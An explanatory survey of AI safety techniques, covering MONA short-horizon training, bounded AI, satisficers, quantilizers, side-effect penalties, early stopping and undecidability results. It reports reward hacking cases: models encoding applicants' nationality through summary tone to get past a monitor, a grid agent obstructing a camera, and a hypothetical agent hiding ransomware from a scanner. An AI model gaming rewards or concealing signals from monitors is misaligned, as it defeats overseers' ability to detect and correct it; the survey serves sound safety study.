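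Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied short-horizon training to working language models at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires a combination of at least two steps. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, but this fails if nobody can recognise the behaviour as bad.

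Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later rewards. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards. It trains the system to choose the action with the highest value of

*r*<sup>I</sup> + *r*<sup>A</sup>,

where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the overseer can see. A step that prepares a strategy the overseer does not understand earns nothing extra.

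In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the test cases for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and that the code then earns 0.5 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones (these figures are invented). Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favours trivial tests, with a total of 1.9 against 1.4 for thorough ones. MONA trains the first step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so the model has no incentive to make them trivial.

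Farquhar and colleagues ran each training method ten times. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were correct but too easy. That model earned more of the measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to instruct the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

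In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality.

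The ordinary model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. One Welsh applicant earned barely more than she spent, but her summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. The summary for an English applicant with identical finances warned of very little disposable income. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model had scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

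The third experiment used a much simpler agent that moved blocks around a grid. It was meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would detect the block and end the episode. However, the agent could obstruct the camera's view and collect the reward for two blocks. An agent that looked one step ahead, with accurate approval, pushed in only one block. Agents with long horizons learned to obstruct the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still performed well without obstructing the camera.

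Automated graders approved the steps in the first two experiments, and in the third Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a strategy they already knew to be good. The experiments support the claim that short-horizon training removes this kind of cheating. But because no person approved any of the steps, they don't show whether human overseers could give good enough approval in harder work.

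Designers who use MONA lose good surprises as well as bad ones. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems because they think bad surprises currently pose limited danger. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that just lists the expected answers. Designers have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge and too small to do serious harm.

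### Limits inside and outside a domain

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi calls the danger "unbounded atomic optimization", meaning that one or more systems together can change the world without limit and nobody can interrupt the change partway. The description does not assume any particular design, so it covers both a single maximiser and a group of services that people no longer control.

Bounded AI, an idea from 2025, is meant to prevent both halves of Shimi's problem. Designers would withhold some of the abilities a system would need to cause a catastrophe, and would make sure that people could still halt it. They would specify both kinds of limit separately for the domain in which the system works and for the world outside. The specification for a system that runs a town's water pumps might look like this.

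| | Limit on effects | Means of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the water network | Mechanical valves keep the pressure within a safe range | Staff can switch to manual control within a minute |
| Outside the water network | The system has no internet connection and cannot spend money | Staff check the river level daily and can close the intake by hand |

The limits outside the domain should generally be stricter, because designers know less about what could happen there. People also need stronger assurance that they can interrupt the system in time if its possible effects are larger or less certain. Designers can't write such a specification for a domain they understand poorly. This rules out giving a bounded system the whole of AI safety research, for example, although it might do some parts that people can check.

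The proposal relies on the conjecture that a machine can deliver the main benefits of superintelligence without the combination of abilities that would make it catastrophic. DeepMind's AlphaFold is an encouraging example. It predicts the shapes of proteins, which is very useful to biologists, and it cannot write a persuasive letter or break into a computer. But protein structure is a well-defined problem with good data, so AlphaFold's success is weak evidence that a similarly narrow machine could manage a company or plan a city. Supporters could also point out that language models in early 2025 were strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others. However, nobody had designed that unevenness for safety, and it may not last as models improve.

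### Bounded parts and an unbounded whole

Limits on individual programs do not limit how often they run or what they do together. Suppose a company connects four services. One forecasts demand, another writes advertisements, a third buys materials, and a scheduler starts the next job whenever one finishes. Each run lasts at most an hour and has a small budget, but the company can still keep expanding for years, and none of the services measures how the expansion affects people nearby.

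Drexler replied that a collection of services need not behave like a single maximiser. Designers can also control how the services communicate and what resources each one gets, even if the inner workings of each service remain opaque. He did not regard the problem as solved. One of his questions for further research was how competition might produce harmful strategic behaviour in systems that are not nominally agents.

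Farquhar and colleagues found a small example of the problem in a variant of the loan experiment. One model learned to write the summaries, and a second, fixed model made the decisions. Approval for each summary depended on how good the resulting decision was. Although the first model was trained only on its own step, it learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the second model's decisions came to depend on those signals. Together the models did what the rules were meant to prevent, even though each kept to its own task. The effect did not appear when a language model judged the summary without seeing the resulting decision.

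The objection therefore gives designers a reason to limit the whole system as well as its parts. In the company, a cap on total spending would slow the expansion, and requiring a person to approve each new round of work would give someone a regular chance to stop it. Neither rule would help much if the person approving the work looked only at profits.

### Tools against agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that advanced AI would more naturally be a tool than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to a driver, who decides whether to take it. Yudkowsky replied that year that such a tool could still be dangerous. A driver can easily check a route, but a plan for a harder problem might be too complicated for anyone to check, so following it would mean trusting the machine.

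In 2016, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that firms using agents will tend to beat firms using tools, because an agent that acts by itself avoids the cost and delay of waiting for a human decision. He also expected agents to become more capable, because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and calculations can learn more efficiently.

Drexler answered by distinguishing tactical decisions from strategic ones. He conceded that the need for speed in markets and on battlefields can push people to hand over tactical control. He argued that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest it to a person. However, much commercial work lies between these cases. Repairing a large program takes hundreds of small choices, and a programmer who had to approve every one would save little time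 by using the machine.

The agents that companies deployed for such work in 2026 fit Drexler's picture only in part. A customer typically gives the agent a job, sometimes with a limit on time or spending, and the run ends when the job does. Developers also still separate training from use, as Drexler recommended. But he expected broad ability to come mainly from combining narrower services, and a single general model can now write software, search the web and draft a report. The agent also often chooses its own sequence of steps and tools during a run that may last hours. The limits on how long a job lasts are therefore clearer than the limits on how the agent does it. Buyers have moved in the direction Branwen predicted, toward agents that choose their own methods.

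Farquhar and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers were increasingly training language models over many steps, a practice that MONA would restrict. Even if one developer adopts tighter bounds, a competitor can still build an unbounded system. Drexler hoped that AI services for security could contain such a system if defenders had them in place before it appeared.

### Valuable work that needs dangerous abilities

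A program that designs medicines has to predict which molecules will harm the body, and the same knowledge could help someone design a poison. Automated psychotherapy and software for life-critical equipment raise similar problems, because the skill that makes these systems useful also makes their errors or misuse harmful. For such work, there may be no level of ability that is both high enough to be valuable and low enough to be safe.

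One reply is to divide the work. Drexler thought that separate systems could automate different parts of medical research under human oversight, so that none of them would need a general definition of human welfare. A program that proposes molecules also does not need to learn about politics or persuasion. Such divisions make it harder for a program to cause a disaster by itself. They do much less to prevent misuse, because whoever controls the whole collection has all of its abilities.

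Farquhar and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which dividing the work would be difficult. Developers train an agent to make money by using a computer, and it discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. This requires little more than email and the ability to write code, which many honest jobs also require. A scanner might catch the first attempts, but if the developers then use the scanner's results in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval, so training would not teach the agent to hide it. The agent could still write ransomware, so the developers would still need the scanner.

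## Settling for good enough and penalising side effects

A machine with a fixed task and a short deadline can still pick the highest-scoring plan it finds, and that plan may be harmful. Designers can also change what counts as success. The machine might stop at a plan that is good enough, choose at random among good plans, aim for a middling result, or lose points for changing the world more than the task requires.

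### The first satisfactory answer

The idea of stopping at "good enough" comes from the economist Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon saw no evidence that people in complex situations calculate the best action, as economic theory assumed they did. He suggested that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, with the boundary at an "aspiration level", and take the first satisfactory option they come across. He later named this satisficing.

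Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. The seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next.

Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. When he looked only for a clearly good line in two such positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013) explains why finding the best solution takes so much longer. A program that guarantees the shortest route must find it and also verify that no shorter one exists, and the time this verification takes typically grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A robot delivering mail in a large enough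 building would use up its eight-hour day before it finished checking. Hansson and Mayer add that if computing time counts against a solution, the time spent proving that it is the best lowers its overall value.

These arguments are about how much effort a search takes, and a search that takes little effort need not be safe. Suppose the machine planning for the town's water shortage accepts the first plan that scores 70 or more. If it works upward from plan A, it stops at G, which is harmless. If it works downward from J, it stops immediately at J, the harmful plan.

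A machine that searches in random order finds J first among the four acceptable plans a quarter of the time. This is better than what a maximiser does, which is to pick J every time. But a machine with good heuristics looks first where high scores are likely, so its search order isn't random. Simon observed that we have no theory to predict the order in which a chess player examines moves, and so can't easily predict which satisfactory move the player will choose.

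The threshold may also change. Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce. If the machine made this decision repeatedly and raised its threshold by 10 after each success, only J would meet the threshold after three successes.

### Turning into a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raises a different objection. His satisficer aims only for its expected score to reach a set level. A maximiser with the same goal can expect to do at least as well. A satisficer that can modify its own program could therefore reach its target by rewriting itself as a maximiser and leaving the maximiser to work out how. If the rewriting is easy and the task is complicated, this may be the simplest way to succeed.

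A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximiser to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected prize of nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine, which meets it.

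The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most other cases. If a satisficer can already reach its target, it has no reason to prefer rewriting itself. Armstrong replied that rewriting itself would also satisfy the machine, so nothing prevents it. Rewriting is then another plan that meets the threshold, like J, and the search order determines whether the machine picks it. Universal search might be an especially bad order because it gives short programs the most time, and a bare instruction to maximise could be much shorter than a program containing a good plan for the town's water.

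The argument also depends on what the target applies to. Armstrong's satisficer applies it to the average result, so with a target of nine paperclips it would accept a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, which averages ten. Another reader suggested giving no credit for any paperclip after the ninth. The gamble would then be worth almost nothing, so the machine would make nine paperclips and have no reason to become a maximiser that seeks such gambles. But it already maximises a different goal, one with an upper limit, and it could still keep checking its paperclips forever for the reasons Bostrom gave.

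### Picking at random from the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a form of satisficing that does not depend on the order of the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans a human would propose and the probability of each. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

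The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer handles probabilities. Let *D*(*a*) be the chance that the planner proposes plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the chance that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer gives most plans a probability of zero and divides the probabilities of the rest by *q*, so that they add up to 1. If a plan straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. So for every plan,

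*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* does, which is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all the plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the planner's. So the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the planner's, even though nobody has told the machine which plans are harmful.

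With *q* = 0.12, the top 12 per cent of the ten plans consists of J, which human planners propose with probability 0.01, and I, which they propose with probability 0.11. The quantilizer picks J with probability 0.01/0.12, or 8.3 per cent, and otherwise picks I. Its average score is 90.8, against 50.5 for the human planners. Because J is the only harmful plan, the quantilizer's expected harm is 1/0.12, or about 8.3, times that of the planners, which is the most the guarantee allows.

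Other values of *q* give different compromises between the human planner and the maximiser.

| *q* | Chance of picking J | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 73.0 |
| 0.12 | 8.3% | 90.8 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 92.0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100 |

Reducing *q* from 1 to 0.5 raises the average score by 22.5 points and the chance of J by one percentage point. Reducing it from 0.12 to 0.05 adds only 1.2 points to the score but more than doubles the chance of J.

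Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is, in one sense, the best method available. Suppose designers know only how much harm the planners' proposals do on average. A method that picks some plan twenty times as often as the planners do might then do twenty times the harm, since that plan could account for all of it. If designers want to limit the harm to at most 1/*q* times the planners' average, they get the highest score by giving the top-scoring plans as much probability as that limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

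MIRI argues that quantilizers may also escape the objection that a satisficer would build a maximiser, because a quantilizer will rarely hand the job to a maximiser if human planners would hardly ever do so. Again, though, the quantilizer can be up to 1/*q* times as likely to do it as the planners are. If planners would do it once in a thousand cases, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 might do it up to 10 per cent of the time. Programmers routinely hand hard problems to optimisation software, so among them the choice may not be rare.

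### Ten decisions in a row

The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes many separate decisions. Over ten independent decisions like the one about water, it has about a 58 per cent chance of picking J at least once (1 − (11/12)<sup>10</sup>). Human planners have a chance of just under 10 per cent.

Harm that needs a combination of unusual choices is a more serious problem. Suppose a disaster happens only if the town chooses J three times in a row. Human planners would do this once in a million attempts. The quantilizer would do it about once in 1,700, or 579 times as often, because the factor of 8.3 multiplies at each of the three steps. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

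Designers could instead apply the quantilizer once, to plans covering all the decisions. The disaster would then be at most 8.3 times as likely as with human planners, but the quantilizer would lose much of its advantage. If it chose from the top 12 per cent of ten-decision plans, its average score for each decision would fall from 90.8 to about 64, because a plan can reach the top 12 per cent while including several poor choices.

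### Where the trusted distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and the obvious source for that distribution is a record of what people do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, used such records to test quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed proxy score. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but the proxy measured only how far to the right it was. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball game, the player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as cheating.

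In each task, Carey compared an ordinary maximiser, a program that imitated human players, and quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human games. The maximisers exploited the flaws in the scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every task. But plain imitation did somewhat better than the quantilizers in the car and pinball tasks, and only the most selective quantilizer, with *q* = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation at hopping. These results support imitating people over maximising a bad score, but give much weaker support for adding a quantilizer to imitation.

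Carey also showed that the theoretical guarantee needs a limit on how much benefit the score can leave out. Suppose plan A, which scores only 10, also saves the town's hospital, which the score does not count. Human planners would choose A 11 per cent of the time, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.12 would never choose it. If uncounted benefits can be arbitrarily large, only imitation keeps its guarantee. In Carey's experiments, only the pinball task met the condition for the quantilizer's guarantee, yet quantilizers did best at hopping.

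Harder problems also require a smaller *q*, which weakens the protection against harmful plans. If a human planner would think of a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to have a good chance of finding it. At that value, harmful plans can be up to a million times as likely as they would be from the human planner. The method then works only if harmful plans are much rarer among human proposals than successful ones, and for problems far beyond human ability, nobody could collect enough proposals to check whether they are.

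A language model trained to predict human writing could supply the base distribution, since it can produce millions of proposals with little compute. But it would have to predict rare behaviour accurately. If it assigned a probability of one in a thousand to a plan that no person would ever propose, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could pick that plan a tenth of the time.

Developers of language models already use a similar restraint, as *explained simply quantilizers* points out. When they train a model on people's ratings, they often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. However, the penalty applies to the average change, whereas a quantilizer limits the change for each plan separately. On the ten plans, always choosing J would incur a penalty proportional to the logarithm of 100, which a high enough score for J would outweigh. A quantilizer with *q* =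 0.12 would never pick J more than 8.3 per cent of the time, however high J scored.

### Aiming for a range

Satisficers and quantilizers still treat a higher score as better, or at least as no worse. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their machine measures what happens in several ways and has a set of acceptable average results, called an aspiration set. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each gives an aspiration set with three measures. Buying an eleventh piece would not make the result better.

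With a single measure, the method is fairly simple. Suppose the town wants an average score between 55 and 65:

1. The machine picks a plan freely, by any rule the designers like. Say it picks C, which scores 30.
2. Since 30 is too low, it picks a second plan on the other side of the target, such as I, which scores 90.
3. It mixes the two at random, making the free choice as likely as the target allows. Here it chooses C with a probability of 58 per cent and I with a probability of 42 per cent, for an average of 55.

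In a task with many steps, the machine repeats this at each step, adjusting the target for what it has already achieved and shrinking it if necessary so that it always stays within reach. With two measures, the machine first works out three reference strategies, whose results form the corners of a triangle. It can reach any average result inside the triangle by mixing these strategies. Each extra measure adds one more reference strategy.

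Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure always meets an achievable target, as long as the machine has the probability of every outcome and can never return to an earlier situation. An upper limit on the target also removes one reason for endless effort. If Soares's broom aims for a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 that the cauldron is full, it has no reason to make another check that would raise the probability to 0.99.

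But the range applies only to the average, so the machine can meet it by mixing extremes. A reservoir that is empty half the time and overflowing the other half is, on average, half full. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the results close together. A middling target also doesn't exclude harmful plans. In the second step above, the machine could have balanced C with J instead of I, and would then have chosen J 36 per cent of the time.

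The safety of the method therefore depends largely on how the machine uses its freedom to choose actions. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria. One is similarity to a default strategy, perhaps learned from people, which resembles a quantilizer's base distribution. Another is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the machine could make the future, whether by malfunction or on purpose. A machine that can choose among eight different final outcomes, each certain to follow from one action, has a disordering potential of three bits. A machine that avoids high disordering potential stays out of positions in which it could cause chaos, even if it has no plan to do so.

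Dima and colleagues advise against maximising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problems of maximisation. They recommend choosing at random, with a preference for safer actions, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Their numerical experiments concern how much computation the reference strategies require, so they provide no direct evidence that the method reduces harm.

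### Charging for side effects

Another approach keeps the maximiser but penalises it for changing the world. A penalty for change in general might cover kinds of harm the designers forgot to list. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability in 2018. Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation the following year.

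Relative reachability penalises an action according to how much harder it makes other states of the world to reach. If a robot breaks a vase, the penalty is large because nobody can return to any state in which the vase is whole. The penalty is small if the robot moves the vase to another table, since it can easily put the vase back.

Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. The designers give the machine a set of extra goals, which can be random, and the machine estimates how well it could achieve each one after acting and after doing nothing. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

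score(*a*) − λ × average of |*V<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) − *V<sub>i</sub>*(nothing)|,

where *V<sub>i</sub>* is how well it could achieve extra goal *i*, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the machine from collecting resources that would help with many goals.

Suppose plan J would change the machine's ability to achieve three extra goals by 5, 6 and 4 points, an average of 5. Plan I would change it by an average of 1. With λ = 1, J is worth 100 − 5 = 95 and I is worth 90 − 1 = 89, so the machine still picks J. With λ = 10, J is worth 50 and I is worth 80, so it picks I. When λ is above 90, both plans are worth less than doing nothing, which is worth zero. So designers have to find a value of λ between 2.5 and 90 without knowing in advance which plans are harmful.

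Both measures need a baseline, a state of the world to compare the results with, and each obvious choice can reward strange behaviour:

- If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the machine gains by preventing changes that would have happened anyway. It might stop residents from building new houses.
- If the baseline is the world as it would have been without the machine, the machine may undo its own good work. After repairing a dam that was about to burst, it could collect its reward and then break the dam, because the town would have flooded without it.
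- If the machine compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, it has no such reason to break the dam. But if it opens a sluice gate to inspect it, it has no reason to close the gate afterwards, since leaving it open now counts as doing nothing. Designers can make the machine forecast delayed effects when it opens the gate, though this depends on the quality of its forecasts.

Armstrong described another loophole in 2020. A machine could build a second machine to do the work and restrain the first. The first machine's ability to achieve its extra goals would then hardly change, so it would incur almost no penalty, however much the second machine did.

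Tests in simple simulated worlds have been encouraging. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of environments based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With just one randomly generated extra goal, their agent completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused. But "doing nothing" is harder to define for a machine that manages a town's water than it is in SafeLife, because the pumps may fail if the machine stops working. The penalty also applies whether or not people want a change, so it counts against a new reservoir that the whole town has asked for.

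### Stopping training before the score misleads

Designers can also limit how long a machine trains on a proxy score. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a version of this in which training on a proxy first improves performance on the true goal and then worsens it.

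Karwowski and colleagues generated many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each one, they chose a true reward at random and created a series of proxies by mixing it with a second random reward. They then trained agents on each proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. It fell less for agents with short time horizons, which fits the case for short-horizon training. Because the rewards were random, we can't use the 19.3 per cent figure to estimate how often proxies written by people would fail.

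Their geometric explanation describes a machine's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in which the machine tries to move. At first the machine moves straight in the proxy reward's direction. If the angle between this direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the machine reaches a side of the solid, it can only slide along that side, which may raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

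A simplified example has two quantities, the power of the town's pumps and the amount of water they take from a pond, each between 0 and 1. The proxy is power plus half the water taken. People value power but want to keep the pond, so the value to them is power minus half the water taken.

| Stage of training | Power | Pond water | Proxy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
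| Pumps reach full power | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Until the pumps reach full power, training improves both the proxy and the value to people. After that, training can raise the proxy only by draining the pond.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop training. If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. In the example, θ is about 53 degrees, which makes the limit 0.89. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit in the first stretch of training and only 0.5 in the second, so training stops when the pumps reach full power. This avoids the fall but misses the best result for people, which is full power with no pond water and has a value of 1.

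The rule prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It stops training as soon as the true reward might start to fall, and in most cases more training would have helped. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

Designers must also supply θ, which Karwowski and colleagues could calculate because they had created the true rewards themselves. If θ is larger than designers believe, the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the machine's true performance, even if this is expensive. That could work when experts can judge the results, but if the machine's plans are too complicated for anyone to evaluate, the estimate of θ could be as unreliable as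 the proxy.

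## What computability theory says about halting a machine

Computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer, shows that no method can correctly determine for every program whether it would do harm or never stop. This limits what designers can learn by inspecting programs before running them, which they might do if they can't be sure that a score reflects what people want. Some researchers conclude that people cannot control advanced AI. Others reply that the theorems still allow proofs about particular machines, especially those designed to be easy to check.

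### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. Suppose a predictor could always answer correctly. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code, loops forever if the prediction is that it will halt, and halts if the prediction is that it will run forever. The predictor would be wrong in both cases, so no predictor can always be correct.

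The difficulty comes from programs that never halt. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but waiting alone can never show that a program will run forever.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem holds that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for all programs, unless the answer is the same for all of them. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a program ever outputs the letter X. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check. Whether a program harms people depends on what it does, so the theorem applies even with a precise definition of harm.

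### A perfect harm detector

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove this for harm directly. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect harm detector. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T with any input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so it can't hurt anyone, but nobody knows whether it halts.
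3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. The detector's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts. Since this works for every T and I, the detector would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect harm detector.

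In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example where nobody knows whether a program is harmless. The program checks the even numbers from 4 upward, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it opens a safe that it must never open. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor found a counterexample among numbers up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>.

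An observer who sees the safe open has proof that the program broke the rule, but too late to prevent it. No general method can confirm, for every program that obeys the rule, that it will keep the safe shut. Pérez-Acle shows that other rules are even harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every customer, no general method can confirm either that it complies or that it doesn't. Answering one customer doesn't guarantee that the program will answer the next, and a stuck program looks the same as a slow one.

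Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input can be as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, no procedure can always let the machine run when it would be harmless and stop it when it would be harmful. They accept that approximate methods might still work, with a small but nonzero error rate. They also point out that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that nothing terrible has happened so far, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

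The proof concerns prediction and does not show that people would be unable to interrupt the machine. An operator could prevent any harm by unplugging a computer running HaltHarm at any time before T finished but, as Wiener warned, would have difficulty knowing when to do so.

### The claim that nobody can control AI

In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) argues more broadly that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. He says people can at best hope for "safer AI", never completely safe AI, and that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) likewise argue from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

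Yampolskiy deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, reasoning that a solution for the hardest case would also work for easier ones. But a problem that is unsolvable in its hardest form can still be easy in others. Yampolskiy concedes that people can fully verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who declares safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute.

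People may also be able to control a machine without being certain that it is safe. Engineers cannot be certain that a bridge will stand, but they can make its collapse very unlikely. Yampolskiy is right that people should demand a much lower risk when everyone could die. A one in a hundred chance of extinction would be intolerable, while a one in a trillion chance might be smaller than other risks that people already live with. The theorems show that no general method can guarantee zero errors, but not how large the remaining risk would be for any particular machine.

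### Proofs about particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021). CSER accepts that no procedure can judge every program, but points out that engineers need to judge only the programs they intend to run. It compares this with mathematics, where no method can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. CSER argues that writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and that engineers can write code in ways that make proofs easier.

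CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run every program. People can in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do. Designers could build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and CSER sees no reason this would stop it from surpassing people at the tasks people care about.

This restriction would rule out more useful work than CSER suggests. Coding agents are useful largely because they write and run new programs, and nobody can list those programs in advance. Still, a program that sorts invoices doesn't need to depend on an unsolved problem in mathematics. In practice, the difficulty is more often complexity, and CSER acknowledges that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that nobody foresees.

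A checker can also avoid the theorems by rejecting some safe programs. The Linux operating system does this with small programs that extend its core. It admits those that its checker can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that would have done no harm. Such caution can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest version of the idea, a rule that admits a program only if the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in it. The test covered every possible miniature program with three, four or five states. The rule never admitted an unsafe program, but the share of safe programs it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent with three states to 47.3 per cent with five.

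Refinement cannot remove the problem entirely. For any reliable checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that looks for a proof that the checker will approve it, opens the safe if it finds one, and otherwise does nothing. A reliable checker can never approve this program, so the program never opens the safe. The checker therefore fails to approve a harmless program that is only slightly longer than the checker itself.

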